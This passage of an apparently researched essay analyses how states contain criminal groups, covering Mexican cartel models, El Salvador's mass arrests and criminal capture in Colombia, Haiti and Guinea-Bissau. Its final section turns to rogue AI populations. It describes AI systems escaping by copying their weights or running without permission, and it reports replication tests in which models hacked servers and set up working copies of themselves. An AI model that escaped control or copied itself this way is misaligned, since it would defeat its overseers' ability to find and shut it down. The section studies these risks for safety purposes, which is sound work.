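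Removing leaders also seems to work better against insurgencies than against cartels. Calderón and colleagues cite Patrick Johnston's finding that insurgencies were more likely to end after governments removed a leader than after they tried and failed. A rebel movement may depend on its leader's authority or ideas, but a cartel can usually find a replacement who wants the money.

### What would settle the dispute

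Johnston's method would improve the Mexican studies. Whether a raid catches its target often depends on luck, such as whether he left the house an hour earlier. Researchers with data on failed raids could compare what happened after near misses and after captures, in places the government had considered equally worth raiding. Calderón and colleagues wanted to do this but had no such data, though Mexico's armed forces presumably have some.

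To measure the trade, researchers would need wholesale prices adjusted for purity and estimates of consumption that don't depend on police activity, such as drug residues in city wastewater. If rivals couldn't replace a weakened cartel's supply, the price should rise sharply and stay high, and residues should fall. Seizures are a poor measure because they can rise when police search more trucks, even if the amount of cocaine on the road hasn't changed.

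Claims about the threat to the state need separate evidence. For five or ten years after a cartel breaks up, researchers could count attacks on officials and convictions of mayors and police commanders for working for traffickers. They would also need to ask residents regularly whether they pay extortion. The strategy's defenders would have a strong case if attacks and high-level corruption fell without a rise in extortion, even if the price of cocaine did not change.

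## Whether mass imprisonment can end a gang

When police capture a cartel's leader, thousands of members below him stay free, and one of them takes his job. A state could instead try to imprison so many ordinary members that the group can't replace them. Mathematical models of Mexico's cartels suggest that more imprisonment would do little good. But El Salvador has tried mass imprisonment since March 2022, and gangs that had ruled many poor neighborhoods for decades have almost disappeared from the streets.

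### A model of Mexico's cartels

Nobody has a list of cartel members, so Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*, estimated membership from the cartels' losses. They assumed that cartel members made up 10 percent of the people killed or reported missing in Mexico from 2012 to 2021, and 5 percent of those sent to prison. They then searched for the starting membership and rates of recruitment and loss that best reproduced these losses. This gave an estimate of 115,000 members in 2012 and about 175,000 in 2022.

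In 2022 the cartels recruited about 19,000 people. The state imprisoned about 6,000 members, and the cartels lost another 7,000 or so to killings, disappearances and retirement, so they grew by about 6,000. The state would have had to imprison twice as many members, about 12,000, just to stop the growth.

The researchers also simulated what different policies would do by 2027, compared with 2022:

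| Policy | Cartel members | Weekly cartel-related deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No change | +26% | +40% |
| Double imprisonment | +6% | +8% |
| Halve recruitment | −11% | −25% |

This comparison favors cutting recruitment partly because it is the bigger change. Halving recruitment keeps 9,500 people a year out of the cartels, while doubling imprisonment removes only 6,000 more. The comparison also leaves out the cost of each policy. Rojas (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, points out that a government could do both. With the 2022 flows, doing both would shrink the cartels by 9,500 members a year.

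*Reducing Cartel Violence* (Prieto-Curiel, Grass and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that includes costs, also favors a combination. It looks for the cheapest long-run policy against the two largest cartels. That policy would roughly triple payments to people at risk of recruitment, to about $2,600 a year, and raise security spending to seven times its present level at first and about 16 times within a decade. Even this would save only 11 percent of the cost of violence over 30 years. A plan that relies so heavily on enforcement is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that reducing recruitment is "the only way."

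The membership estimate is also uncertain. Caulkins, Kilmer and Reuter (2023) note that there is little evidence for the 10 and 5 percent shares. If both shares were actually twice as high, the cartels could be twice as large and the model would fit about as well.

They also doubt that a government could hold recruitment down, because cartels can offer better pay. A 1 percent rise in US retail drug prices would bring in about $1.5 billion, or more than $8,500 per cartel member. Zissis, in *The Math Behind Cartel Recruitment in Mexico*, reports that a ledger authorities allegedly found after El Mencho's death showed some Jalisco cartel members earning as little as $140 a week, or about $7,300 a year. The extra money could more than double their pay.

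### What a prison sentence prevents

In *Why Locking Up Cartel Members Does not Work*, Prieto-Curiel (2025) simulated the lives of Mexican men born in 1990 and estimated that 15,000 to 16,000 of them join a cartel at some point. The average recruit could stay active for about 42 years if nothing stopped him. He spends 3.8 of those years in prison, so prison prevents about 9 percent of the recruits' potential cartel activity. Killings prevent another 33 percent and retirement 12 percent, and the remaining 46 percent still takes place.

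Doubling every sentence would only cut that 46 percent to 41 percent. Only about a third of recruits ever go to prison, and those who do have spent an average of nearly ten years in a cartel first. Some of the men serving longer sentences would have died or retired anyway.

The most important assumption is that every released member rejoins his cartel. If none did, the activity suffered would fall to 36 percent even with today's sentences. Prieto-Curiel also assumes that members do nothing for the cartel while in prison, which overstates the benefit of prison if they can run operations from their cells. He assumes that longer sentences deter nobody from joining, which may understate the benefit.

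Simulating longer sentences leaves each member's chance of arrest unchanged, so it is weak evidence about mass arrests. In 2022 Mexico imprisoned only about 3 in every 100 cartel members. The 2023 model suggests that a sudden, very large sweep could work, because recruitment in the model grows with membership while the number of people jailed each year stays fixed. At 2022 rates, every 100 members bring in about 11 recruits a year and lose four people to causes other than prison, a net gain of seven. A population of 175,000 therefore gains about 12,000 people a year before arrests, twice the 6,000 who are arrested. If a sweep cut the population below about 86,000, it would gain fewer than 6,000 a year, and the same number of arrests would shrink it every year.

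In this simplified version, a state that imprisoned just over half the members at once, and kept them there, could then eliminate the cartels with ordinary policing. The true threshold is probably lower, since smaller cartels would kill fewer of each other's members. Unlike Mexico, El Salvador has come close to testing this.

### El Salvador's state of exception

El Salvador's two main gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, began in the United States among refugees from the Salvadoran civil war and expanded in El Salvador after the war ended in 1992 (Midziak and Znojek, *International Echoes of El Salvador's Public Security Model*, 2026). The UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2025) cites estimates that add up to about 118,000 members, or 2 percent of the population. Several governments had already tried and failed to dismantle the gangs with aggressive *mano dura* (iron fist) policing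 (Papadovassilakis, *El Salvador's (Perpetual) State of Emergency*).

Between 25 and 27 March 2022, the gangs killed at least 87 people. President Nayib Bukele's government responded with a state of exception, which suspended detainees' right to a lawyer and the rule that police must bring them before a judge within 72 hours. The legislature has renewed it every month since, most recently until 26 December 2026. By November 2026 the authorities had arrested 93,694 people and won more than 12,500 convictions, according to Infobae's *El Salvador prorrogó el régimen de excepción ante alertas por reclutamiento* (2026).

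About 1.8 percent of El Salvador's population, including 3.3 percent of men, was in prison at the end of 2024, according to Amnesty International's *“Security” Without Rights* (2026). That is roughly 2.6 percent of adults, assuming that about 70 percent of Salvadorans and nearly all prisoners are adults.

El Salvador's official homicide rate fell from 106 per 100,000 residents in 2015 to 1.9 in 2024, and El Metropolitano Digital's *Asamblea aprueba la prórroga número 50 del régimen de excepción* (2026) gives a rate of 1.3 in April 2026. The count leaves out people killed in clashes with the authorities and bodies found in mass graves. Most of the decline came before the mass arrests, since the rate was already about 18 in 2021.

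The gangs may have been responsible for part of that earlier decline. In December 2021 the US Treasury sanctioned two Salvadoran officials and alleged that Bukele's government had given the gangs money and other benefits in return for political support and fewer killings. Journalists later published recordings in which one of the officials appeared to discuss the arrangement's collapse with gang members. Amaya reports in *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* that press investigations traced the March 2022 killings to that collapse. Bukele has denied making a deal. Earlier governments negotiated with the gangs, and homicides fell sharply during a truce in 2012 and rose to their 2015 peak after it broke down. So a low homicide rate doesn't prove that the gangs are gone, because they have cut back on killing before while keeping control of their neighborhoods.

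The fall in extortion is better evidence, since gangs that were only keeping quiet would have gone on collecting. Complaints fell by 54 percent in 2023. They rose slightly in early 2025 but stayed far below their earlier level. Many victims were once too frightened to complain, so if they now feel safer, the true decline may be larger. Street vendors and shop owners in central San Salvador told USIP, a US research institute, that they no longer made regular payments.

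For *Bukele Government Dismantled Gang Presence in El Salvador* (2023), Martínez, Lemus and Martínez visited 14 communities that gangs had controlled for years. They found that the gangs had lost their territory, most of their extortion income and their internal structure. This finding is more convincing because their news outlet, El Faro, has long been one of Bukele's strongest critics.

By late 2023 El Salvador's government had detained about 64 percent of the gang members and collaborators known to police. The other 42,000 were still free, many of them in hiding or abroad. In intelligence reports, police called the gangs "weakened" but counted 54 armed groups, mostly in rural areas, according to El Salvador Perspectives' *Internal police reports show significant gang presence remains in El Salvador* (2023).

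### Wrongful arrests and deaths in custody

Bukele has acknowledged that at least 8,000 of the people arrested were innocent, according to DPLF's *International jurists present report on crimes against humanity in El Salvador* (2026). That would be about one in 12 of those arrested by November 2026. The true number could be much higher, because most detainees have not had a trial. About 90 percent were still awaiting one in August 2025. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) notes that legislators extended the limit on pretrial detention to five years that month.

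Infobae's *Con más de 10,000 pandilleros condenados, El Salvador extiende por 56.ª vez* (2026) quotes El Salvador's attorney general as saying that courts had convicted 98 percent of the defendants who had received a verdict. This rate is weak evidence of guilt because the law allows trials of up to 900 people at once and the government's allies have replaced many of the judges.

Socorro Jurídico Humanitario, a Salvadoran legal aid group, counted at least 592 deaths in custody by November 2026 and found no gang profile for 94 percent of the dead. According to The Tico Times' *500 prisoners die in El Salvador custody during Bukele anti gang crackdown* (2026), the group attributed nearly a third of the deaths it had counted by March to a lack of medical care and another 30 percent to violence. The 592 deaths average about 127 a year, slightly more than the roughly 120 homicides implied by the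 official rate for 2024.

Amnesty International and the panel of jurists DPLF describes conclude that the abuses may amount to crimes against humanity. The Tico Times' *El Salvador accused of crimes against humanity* (2026) reports that the government rejects this, and that at a hearing in March a deputy foreign minister denied the jurists' claim of forced disappearances.

### Why the same policy might fail in Mexico

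El Salvador's gangs made most of their money from extortion, which requires someone to threaten the shopkeeper. Once police had arrested the collectors, the income stopped. A Mexican cartel that loses smugglers can still hire new ones with money from customers in the United States. El Salvador's security minister put the gangs' extortion income at up to $2 billion a year and their marijuana profits at $200 million, according to El Salvador in English's *El Salvador’s War on Gangs* (2025). The extortion figure is hard to believe, since it would be about 6 percent of the country's economy, but other accounts agree that extortion was the gangs' main income.

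The gangs were also poorly armed for their size. The authorities had seized 5,574 firearms by September 2026, according to Prensa Libre's *Vigente desde 2022* (2026), or about one for every 17 people arrested. Mexican cartels can fight soldiers with military weapons, so mass arrests there would probably lead to many more deaths.

Salvadoran police could also find gang members more easily. Many had gang tattoos, police already had files on tens of thousands of them, and they lived in known neighborhoods of a small country. Membership was also far more common than in Mexico, where cartel members make up only about 0.13 percent of the population. Suppose police can pick out 80 percent of members but also arrest 1 percent of everyone else by mistake. For every 100,000 residents, they would arrest:

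| | Members arrested | Others arrested | Share of arrests that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador (2% are members) | 1,600 | 980 | 38% |
| Mexico (0.13% are members) | 104 | 999 | 91% |

These error rates are invented, but if the same rates applied in both countries, a larger share of arrests would be mistakes in Mexico than in El Salvador, whatever the rates were. If Mexico arrested the same share of its population as El Salvador has, it would detain about 1.9 million people, roughly 11 times the estimated number of cartel members.

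Bukele also faced few legal obstacles. In May 2021 his party's legislators dismissed the constitutional judges and the attorney general and replaced them in the same session. When the mass arrests began ten months later, no independent court could stop them. Martinez Fernandez, who defended the crackdown in testimony to a US congressional commission, attributes part of its success to treating the gangs as an armed insurgency instead of an ordinary police matter.

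Suspending the need for evidence let police arrest gang members before they could hide or intimidate witnesses. But jailing people with no gang ties did nothing to weaken the gangs. A slower campaign against known members might have achieved much of the same result with fewer wrongful arrests, although no country has shown it can do this on that scale.

### Emergency measures in Honduras and Ecuador

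Honduras declared its own state of exception in December 2022, first in parts of its two largest cities and later in most of the country. It suspended some of the same rights but arrested far fewer people relative to its population. The homicide rate fell from about 36 per 100,000 in 2022 to about 26 in 2024, but it had been falling for most of the previous decade, and extortion remained widespread. The Honduran case suggests that emergency powers alone achieve much less than imprisoning most of a gang's members.

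Ecuador is a closer match for Mexico, because its gangs move cocaine from Colombia and Peru through its ports. In January 2024 President Daniel Noboa declared an "internal armed conflict" against 22 criminal groups and sent the army into the streets and prisons. Homicides fell from about 8,000 in 2023 to about 7,000 in 2024, then rose to more than 9,000 in 2025. The authorities arrested thousands of people, but a far smaller share of the population than El Salvador did, so Ecuador was not a full test of mass imprisonment. Still, its experience fits the idea that gangs that earn money from exports can recover from a crackdown more easily than gangs that live on local extortion.

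### How to tell whether El Salvador's gangs are gone

The Salvadoran government says that gang networks still exist. In its request for the latest renewal of its emergency powers, it described small-scale drug dealing, attempts to recruit minors, and members abroad sending orders through encrypted messages. The government has a reason to emphasize these threats, because it needs them to justify keeping those powers. But if the threats are real, the gangs have survived in some form, and the government is containing them.

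Ending the state of exception would be a good and fairly safe first test of whether the gangs are gone. The criminologist Misael Rivas told Canal 12's *Régimen de excepción* (2026) that detainees would not automatically go free, because their cases would continue. The harsher criminal laws would also remain in force, according to *Salvador. Situation sécuritaire depuis l’état d’urgence* (2025). The government could restore normal rights in a few provinces first and compare them with similar ones where the emergency continued. Independent researchers would need to ask shopkeepers and bus drivers in both groups of provinces whether anyone was demanding money. If extortion returned only where police had lost their emergency powers, the gangs had only been suppressed.

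The roughly 8,000 people already freed provide little evidence about whether gang members return to gangs after release, since the government presumably chose those it thought least likely to be members. A harder test would require courts to release some detainees with known gang histories and researchers to follow them for several years. If these men found no organization to rejoin and didn't build a new one, Prieto-Curiel's assumption that released members return would be wrong for El Salvador.

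The government says it will never release convicted members early, so it may try to avoid this test for decades. The gangs could still die out while their members are in prison if nobody replaces them. The ages of the people police arrest for gang activity would help show whether this is happening. If almost all of them had joined before 2022, the gangs would be dying out as their members aged, but a steady number of teenagers who had joined since then would mean the gangs were still recruiting.

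## What happens when criminal power exceeds the state's

El Salvador could jail most of its gang members because its police and army were far stronger than the gangs and obeyed the president. Containment needs a similar advantage, because a limit on a group's power holds only if the group meets more resistance as it grows. In Colombia, Haiti and Guinea-Bissau, criminals at some point met less resistance as they grew stronger.

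### How growth can weaken the state's response

A larger criminal group alarms the government more, but it also has more money for bribes and more men to carry out threats. Suppose a group grows by 10 percent a year if the police leave it alone, and the police could remove 4,000 members a year if every officer took part. The number they actually remove depends on how many officers the government assigns and how many of those do the job rather than take bribes or stay away out of fear.

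| Members | Yearly growth if left alone | Share of police assigned | Share of those who do the job | Members removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | 10% | 95% | 380 | grows |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 40% | 90% | 1,440 | shrinks |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 80% | 70% | 2,240 | shrinks |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 100% | 50% | 2,000 | grows |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 100% | 30% | 1,200 | grows |

With these invented numbers, the group has a ceiling between 5,000 and 10,000 members and a tipping point between 20,000 and 30,000, beyond which it grows faster than the police can shrink it. Decades of stable containment at the ceiling are therefore weak evidence of what would happen past the tipping point.

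A group of 8,000 would not reach that point through ordinary recruitment, but it might by merging with three other groups of 8,000. The state can also lose its ability to limit the group's size without any change in the group. If the police at full strength could remove only 1,500 members a year, the group would grow at every size in the table.

### Colombia's war over extradition

The Medellín traffickers fought the Colombian state to avoid extradition to the United States under a 1979 treaty, because they would have had far less chance of bribing or threatening their way out of an American prison. On 30 April 1984 gunmen killed the justice minister, Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, weeks after police had raided Tranquilandia, a huge cocaine laboratory in the jungle. The leading traffickers fled to Panama, where they met a former president, Alfonso López Michelsen, and offered to leave the business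 if they could go home without fear of extradition. The government turned them down. President Belisario Betancur, who had opposed extradition until then, began to approve it, and the first suspects left for the United States in January 1985.

Until then the ceiling had worked, since a murder had brought a heavier response. The traffickers then pressured the judges who had to rule on the treaty. Supreme Court judges received death threats during 1985. In November, guerrillas of the M-19 movement seized the court's building in Bogotá, the army stormed it, and about 100 people died, including 11 of the judges. Whether Pablo Escobar helped pay for the attack is still in dispute. In December 1986 the court struck down the law that approved the treaty, because a minister had signed the law in place of the president. The new president, Virgilio Barco, then signed it himself, but the court struck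 it down again. The legal objections may have been sincere, but any judge who rejected them risked his life.

In August 1989 gunmen working for the traffickers killed Luis Carlos Galán, the favorite to win the next presidential election. Barco revived extradition by emergency decree and sent about two dozen suspects to the United States. The traffickers, who called themselves the Extraditables, responded with bombings. In November they destroyed an Avianca airliner, killing all 107 people on board and three on the ground. In December they killed about 60 people outside the headquarters of the security police. Two more presidential candidates, Bernardo Jaramillo and Carlos Pizarro, were murdered during the 1990 campaign, although the evidence points mainly to paramilitary leaders.

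The traffickers also kidnapped journalists and relatives of politicians in 1990, and the government began to bargain. On 19 June 1991 the constitutional assembly voted 51 to 13 to ban the extradition of Colombians. Congress lifted the ban in December 1997 but kept it for earlier crimes.

Violence may not have been the only reason Colombia banned extradition. Many Colombians disliked extradition on grounds of national sovereignty, and traffickers were accused of bribing delegates. When Cosa Nostra carried out a bombing campaign in Italy two years later, the Italian state kept the prison rules that the bombers wanted it to drop. The Colombian traffickers, however, won their main demand, so the limit on criminal power failed on that one policy for more than six years.

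The Medellín traffickers won little else, and they never tried to run the country. The army and police together had well over 150,000 members, paid from taxes. Plenty of officials took bribes or gave in to threats, but others kept filling the vacant jobs. César Gaviria, who had managed Galán's campaign, ran in his place and won. The United States sent $65 million in emergency military aid in 1989, and the Cali traffickers were Escobar's enemies. So when Escobar resumed bombing after escaping in 1992, the state still had the men, money and allies to hunt him down.

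The concession itself may have helped the state recover. With extradition ruled out, other traffickers had less reason to join Escobar's war. This explanation is uncomfortable because it means the state regained its strength partly by giving the bombers what they had asked for.

### How Haiti's gangs outgrew their patrons

Haitian politicians have long used armed groups to win votes and frighten opponents. President Jean-Bertrand Aristide disbanded the army, which had once overthrown him, in 1995, and his supporters later armed young men in the slums. Other politicians and business owners paid gangs to deliver a neighborhood's votes, break up protests or guard warehouses. At that stage the patrons had more power than the gangs, because they controlled the money and could ask the police to leave a gang alone.

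The gangs became less dependent as they earned their own money from kidnapping and from charging tolls on the roads. Jimmy Chérizier, a former police officer, united several of them in 2020 in an alliance called G-9, whose main enemy was another alliance, G-Pèp. Assassins killed President Jovenel Moïse in July 2021, and Haiti has had no elected president since.

BISI's *Gang Governance and State Erosion in Haiti* dates the merger of the two alliances into Viv Ansanm ("living together") to September 2023. ACLED (2024), a project that collects data on armed conflict, reports that the gangs saw a planned Kenyan-led police mission as a threat and joined forces before it arrived. Their truce reduced the fighting among them and left them freer to make money and resist the police. In the model above, a stronger response reduces a group's power, but here the announcement of one seems to have increased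 it.

In early 2024, while Prime Minister Ariel Henry was abroad, the coalition besieged the capital, Port-au-Prince. Its men attacked the airport and police stations and freed thousands of prisoners. Henry could not return and resigned.

By 2025 the gangs held about 90 percent of Port-au-Prince, according to *Brokers and patrons* (2026), published by GI-TOC, a research network on organized crime. They had also set up or absorbed cells in other regions, which they supplied with weapons, men and money. In July 2025 police killed the leader of Kokorat San Ras, a provincial gang, but the gang quickly reorganized and attacked towns north and south of its base.

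The gangs still do not seem to want to abolish the state. GI-TOC argues that their leaders want to be indispensable brokers between the government, businesses and residents. Crisis Group (2025) similarly found that they hoped to place allies in the administration and obtain an amnesty. A gang that lives by taxing trucks and selling its influence has a reason to stop short of causing total collapse. That self-interest limits how far the gangs go, but it has still left most of the capital under their control.

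### Haiti's police and the foreign forces

Haiti has about 10,000 police officers, according to a Haitian Times article that Carroll (2026) reposted in *Bullets Flying in every Direction in Haiti*. That is roughly 80 per 100,000 residents, compared with a worldwide median of around 300.

The Kenyan-led mission to Haiti arrived in June 2024 with 400 officers and never had much more than 1,000 of the 2,500 planned. The United Nations' *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Haiti* (2025) concluded that security had "significantly worsened" in the 18 months after the mission and a transitional government were set up. The mission was probably too small to test whether outside force can restore a limit on criminal power.

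On 30 September 2025 the Security Council replaced it with the Gang Suppression Force, which can have up to 5,500 uniformed members and carry out its own operations against gangs. The new force began patrolling only in June 2026. It had 1,563 uniformed members on 12 October, according to Diario Libre's *Haití sigue atrapado entre la violencia, el aplazamiento electoral* (2026), and 2,181 by late November, according to Infobae's *El Salvador refuerza su presencia en la ofensiva contra las bandas* (2026). El Salvador has sent more than 2,000 additional soldiers since gunmen ambushed four of its men in October. Haiti's government also employs a private American company that uses armed drones.

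All these forces together have perhaps 15,000 members. Some estimates put the gangs at up to 12,000 members, though nobody has a reliable count. When police and soldiers took the Alemão favelas in Rio without much fighting, they outnumbered the traffickers by almost three to one. Matching that ratio in Haiti would require more than 30,000 people, plus more to stay in each district afterward.

The offensive has had some success. A United Nations (2026) report from July describes gangs retreating from parts of the capital, and about 166,000 people had returned home, 89 percent more than in December 2025. But gang members later came back to Bel Air and La Saline, two districts security forces had cleared, according to Radio Télévision Caraibes' *Plus de 1 100 morts en Haïti en trois mois, selon l'ONU* (2026). Diario Libre's *Un miembro de la fuerza multinacional herido y un pandillero muerto*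 (2026) reports that in early December the gangs still controlled most of Port-au-Prince and part of the Artibonite region. Nearly 1.5 million Haitians, about one in eight, have fled their homes and not returned.

The UN counted 5,915 killings in Haiti in 2025. The Rio Times' *Haiti Violence Kills 1,167 in Three Months* (2026) reports at least 1,642 deaths in the first quarter of 2026, 1,408 in the second and 1,167 in the third. The decline is encouraging but a poor measure of gang power, because security operations caused more than half of the third quarter's deaths and injuries, and most of the dead were gang members. Kidnappings rose from 81 to 137 in the same quarter. The UN also documented 44 cases of police carrying out or attempting illegal executions, up from 14, and such killings could drive residents back toward the gangs.

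Soldiers can't fix the courts either. UA.News' *UN warns against unrealistic election dates in Haiti* (2026) reports that 18 of 26 suspects the force had recently detained went free because of problems in the judicial system. The gangs' political allies are another obstacle. Diego Da Rin of Crisis Group, quoted by the Miami Herald, said that even a military victory would be "little more than a pause in the battle" unless the state also ended recruitment and cut the gangs' links to power.

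The Viv Ansanm coalition may break up before the state defeats it. UN experts reported splits within it in October. A breakup would weaken each gang against the police, but the gangs would probably fight each other over territory again, which could put residents in more danger.

### How cocaine captured part of Guinea-Bissau's army

Around 2005, South American traffickers began using Guinea-Bissau, a West African country of about two million people, as a stopover for cocaine bound for Europe, without a war with the state. Planes and boats can deliver the cocaine to the coast or to the Bijagós, an archipelago of 88 islands that the country's small navy barely patrols. Couriers and trucks then carry it north in smaller loads. The traffickers need someone to guard the landing and keep the police away, and soldiers can do both.

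In September 2006, police in Guinea-Bissau seized 674 kilograms of cocaine and arrested two Colombians. Soldiers demanded that the police put the cocaine in the treasury's vault. It disappeared from the vault, and a judge released the Colombians. Antonio Indjai became head of the armed forces after leading a mutiny in 2010, and in April 2012 his soldiers overthrew the government between two rounds of a presidential election.

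The most damaging evidence about the military came from an American sting in April 2013. Drug Enforcement Administration agents posing as Colombian traffickers lured the former navy chief, José Américo Bubo Na Tchuto, onto a boat in international waters and arrested him. Prosecutors said he asked for $1 million for every ton of cocaine he received. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to four years after cooperating. The United States also indicted Indjai, but he stayed in Guinea-Bissau, where the constitution bars the extradition of citizens. He lost his post in 2014 and has never stood trial.

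The navy chief's fee shows how little it can cost to capture a state. A ton of cocaine was worth perhaps $35 million to $40 million wholesale in Europe, so his fee of $1 million a ton was about 3 percent of its value. Ten tons a year at that rate would have brought in $10 million, about 1 percent of the country's economy. But the traffickers only had to pay the few men who controlled the ports and airstrips, and to those men it was a fortune.

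Part of the state kept resisting. The judicial police, a small investigative force, seized 789 kilograms of cocaine in March 2019 and more than 1.8 tons that September. A court convicted 12 people over the larger load, but higher courts later cut the ringleaders' sentences. In September 2024, police working with American agents found 2.6 tons on a jet from Venezuela. Investigators like these can seize shipments but can't arrest a general who commands more guns than they do.

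Guinea-Bissau's military took power again on 26 November 2025, three days after a general election and before officials had announced the results. Its spokesman said politicians and a drug lord had been plotting to manipulate the vote. Critics suspected that President Umaro Sissoco Embaló had arranged the coup to avoid losing, partly because the new ruler, General Horta Inta-a, had been close to him. No public evidence establishes that drug money was behind the coup. The junta promised elections within about a year, but on the coup's first anniversary Inta-a postponed them to 26 November 2028, saying the country lacked the means to hold a credible vote (Associated Press, *Guinea-Bissau's military junta postpones elections until 2028*, 2026).

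Guinea-Bissau remains a key transit point for cocaine bound for Europe, according to allAfrica's *Guinea Bissau* (2026). It is hard to know whether more has passed through since the coup, because fewer seizures could mean either less trafficking or police who no longer dare to look. The coup did remove what little civilian control there was over the officers who guard the coast.

### What a ceiling needs

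| | Colombia, 1984–1991 | Haiti since 2024 | Guinea-Bissau since about 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | State much stronger than the traffickers | Roughly even, even with foreign help | Army stronger than the traffickers, but officers protected them |
| Revenue | Taxes paid for the army and police | Small state budget, and gangs tax the main roads | Small state budget, and drug fees enrich a few officers |
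| Outside support | American money, intelligence and courts | Foreign troops, late and too few | American arrests and indictments |
| Loyalty of officials | Many gave in, but others replaced them | Gangs have political allies, and courts release suspects | Senior officers took part in the trade |

A state needs enough force to beat the groups it faces even if they unite. Haiti's police might have coped with a dozen gangs that spent most of their time fighting each other, but not with the coalition they formed. The state also needs its own money to pay that force. Haiti's revised budget for 2026 is about $2.8 billion, or $225 per resident, and central bank loans fund part of it.

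Force and money help a state only if its officials will use them against criminals. In Guinea-Bissau the army could have driven the traffickers off the islands at any time, but some of its commanders were working for them. Colombia had a lot of corruption too. The difference seems to be that no group there controlled the whole chain of command, so a president could dismiss a bad commander and find another to take on the traffickers.

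Outside support can make up for a shortage of soldiers or money, at least for a while, but it cannot easily replace loyal officials. American courts could imprison Na Tchuto when his own country's courts would not, but cocaine kept arriving. If foreign troops hand suspects to courts that free most of them, the troops have to catch the same men again.

### Whether these are only exceptions in weak states

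A defender of the ceiling could reply that Haiti and Guinea-Bissau are among the poorest and least stable countries in the world, and that criminals have not taken over any capable state. Colombia in the 1980s is the best test of this claim, because it had regular elections, working courts and a civil service, and its economy kept growing while most of Latin America went through a debt crisis.

Colombia's experience partly supports the reply. The state survived, destroyed the Medellín cartel and eventually restored extradition, which neither of the others could have done. But even this capable state had given in on extradition, an issue that mattered to it, after the traffickers killed a justice minister and the likely next president. A state's capacity seems to decide whether and how soon it recovers, but it doesn't guarantee that criminals will stay below the ceiling in the meantime.

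The reply also risks being circular if we call a state weak because criminals overtook it. To avoid that, researchers would have to measure police numbers, tax revenue and convictions of corrupt officials in many countries in a year such as 1980, then see which states later lost control. We can't estimate how often the ceiling fails from three countries chosen because it did. Haiti's state was weak for decades before any gang held most of the capital, so weakness alone does not explain the timing. The merger of the gangs and the loss of an elected government explain it better.

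### Signs that a group is overtaking the state

The number of murders is a poor measure of whether a criminal group is overtaking the state. Guinea-Bissau has had few killings over cocaine because traffickers and officers had little to fight about, whereas Mexico has had tens of thousands in some years without losing its government. A group's demands on officials are more informative. A contained group pays a police officer to ignore a truck, while one that is overtaking the state tries to decide who commands the police or what the law is, and sometimes succeeds. Colombia's traffickers were moving in that direction by 1985, when they threatened the judges who would rule on the extradition treaty, six years before the country banned the extradition of its citizens.

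Outsiders can also look for early signs in what happens after arrests and seizures. Some suspects go free in every country, but if drugs disappear from official custody, or courts regularly release one group's members while convicting its rivals, that group probably has high-level protection. Resignations can show that a group has gained power over officials through fear. Colombia's justice minister, Mónica de Greiff, resigned in September 1989 after threats to her family. The government found a successor, but if nobody had been willing to take the job, the state would have been in much worse trouble than the bombings alone suggested.

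Governments should watch closely for alliances between rival gangs, because these can change the balance of power within weeks. The homicide rate usually falls when gangs stop fighting each other, as it did under Don Berna in Medellín, so a government may be tempted to welcome the truce. Officials should check whether ordinary police patrols can still enter the gangs' districts and stay there. If a visit that used to take two officers now takes an armored convoy, the gangs have gained power even if nobody has died.

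## Whether a lasting population of rogue AI systems is possible

Haiti's gangs had to recruit, arm and pay people to grow. Rogue AI systems could in principle add to their numbers by copying files to other computers. As with gangs, their population would last only if new copies appeared at least as fast as people found and shut down existing ones.

### What a rogue AI population would need

A language model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Other software runs the weights and turns the output into actions, such as typing commands or sending messages. A stored copy does nothing until a person or another AI system starts it on a suitable computer. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) therefore counts only active systems that can help add more, which excludes copies stored on a hard drive, however many there are.

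Copies of a rogue AI need computing power to run, usually from specialized processors called GPUs. They need either an income to rent those processors or the skill to steal time on them. Some copies will stop running when their money runs out, a hosting company closes their account, or an administrator notices them, so the population also needs a way to replace lost copies. A human backer could provide any of these things, but the population might then last only as long as the backer stays interested.

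New systems could enter the population because people release them. For example, someone might download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights), give it some cryptocurrency, and tell it to earn money and keep itself running. It would become rogue, rather than remain that person's tool, once they could no longer redirect it or switch it off. Systems could also escape, either by copying their weights off a developer's servers or by continuing to run on those servers without permission.

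Releases are probably harder to prevent than escapes. Only a few companies run the most capable closed models, and better security at those companies would reduce escapes. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

### What replication tests have found

The best direct evidence on copying comes from Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They asked AI models to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. Success rates rose quickly from one generation of models to the next:

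| Model | Release | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | | 33% |

These rates exclude attempts in which the model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. The Claude and GPT models copied the weights of a Qwen model because they have no access to their own. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to three more machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each new copy attacked the next machine without human help.

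The servers were easy targets because each had one simple weakness and no defensive software, and the instructions gave its address. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have suitable GPUs and are easy to break into. The study is good evidence that current models can replace a lost copy under favorable conditions, but it didn't test whether the models could earn money or survive a determined search.

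Earlier tests had covered more of the necessary skills, but separately. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of 20 groups of tasks in RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests. Success on separate tasks overstates the ability to do them all in a row. A system with a 70 percent chance of completing each of four steps would complete all four only 24 percent of the time.

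The UK government's AI Security Institute found that AI models' success rate on its replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. It saw no model try to replicate without being told to, so escapes may be rare for now. But a person who releases a system can tell it to replicate.

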